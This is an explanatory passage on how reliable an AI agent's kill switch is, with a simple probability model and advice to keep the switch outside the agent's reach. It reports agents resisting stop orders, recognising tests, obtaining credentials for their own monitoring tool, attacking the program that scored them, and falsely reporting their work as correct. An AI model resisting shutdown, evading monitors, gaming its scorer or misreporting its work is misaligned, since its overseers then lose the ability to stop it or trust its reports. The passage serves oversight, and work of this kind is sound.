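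Telling a model whether a situation is real doesn't settle whether it would act differently in a real one. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 acted riskily in 21.25% of 400 scenarios when told that its actions had real consequences, and in 18.75% when told that the scenario was fictional. The difference is only ten scenarios, which could easily be chance, and the model may not have believed either statement.

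Using recordings of real work makes tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged about 95% or more for the benchmark sessions with an order to stop, but 79% for the modified sessions from real developers. They averaged 81% for transcripts of genuine use, so the judges could hardly distinguish the modified sessions from real ones. The models under test may recognise tests better than the judges did, but their low failure rates in the modified sessions are still stronger evidence than the same rates on a benchmark would be.

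### What the rates mean for a switch outside the agent's reach

Even a 97% rate of resistance doesn't mean that a kill switch would fail 97% of the time. In the product of six probabilities at the start, the last factor, *p*₆, was the probability that the agent has not worked against the stop. If *r* is the chance that the agent tries to interfere and *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the probability that interference doesn't defeat the stop is

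*p*₆ = 1 − *r* × *q*

If an agent tries to interfere with the switch 97% of the time but succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, *p*₆ is about 99%, compared with 95% for an agent that tries only 5% of the time but always succeeds. Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach can therefore help more than choosing a more obedient model, and the company has more control over the agent's access than over its obedience.

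Laboratory tests measure *r* under particular conditions and reveal little about *q* at any given company. Researchers often put the shutdown mechanism within the model's reach, because otherwise they couldn't observe interference with it. They also tell the model that the shutdown is coming. An employee who presses a button on her phone doesn't need to warn the agent, and the model can't respond once its program has stopped. A company can lower both *r* and *q* by keeping mentions of planned stops out of the files and messages that the agent reads.

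But the company can't assume that *q* stays low. An agent may gain access to the switch while pursuing its task, even if it isn't trying to avoid a stop. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that monitored them. Independent investigators, whom Perez quotes, thought the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents. A company therefore needs to check what its agent can reach during real work, because the agent may have more access than intended.

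Putting the switch outside the agent's reach also doesn't stop the agent from influencing the decision to use it. If the agent reports that all its merges are correct, the employee has no reason to use the switch. Such a report can be false, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, so the alarm should get its information from the database and the mail server.

The company can also run its own version of the tests with software that Biyani and colleagues have released, which can insert an order to stop into recordings of any agent's work. The company could replay 300 recordings from its own database jobs, with its own model and instructions, and measure how often the agent continues. Even if the agent stopped all 300 times, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, so the button on the employee's phone should still stop the program without relying on the model to obey.
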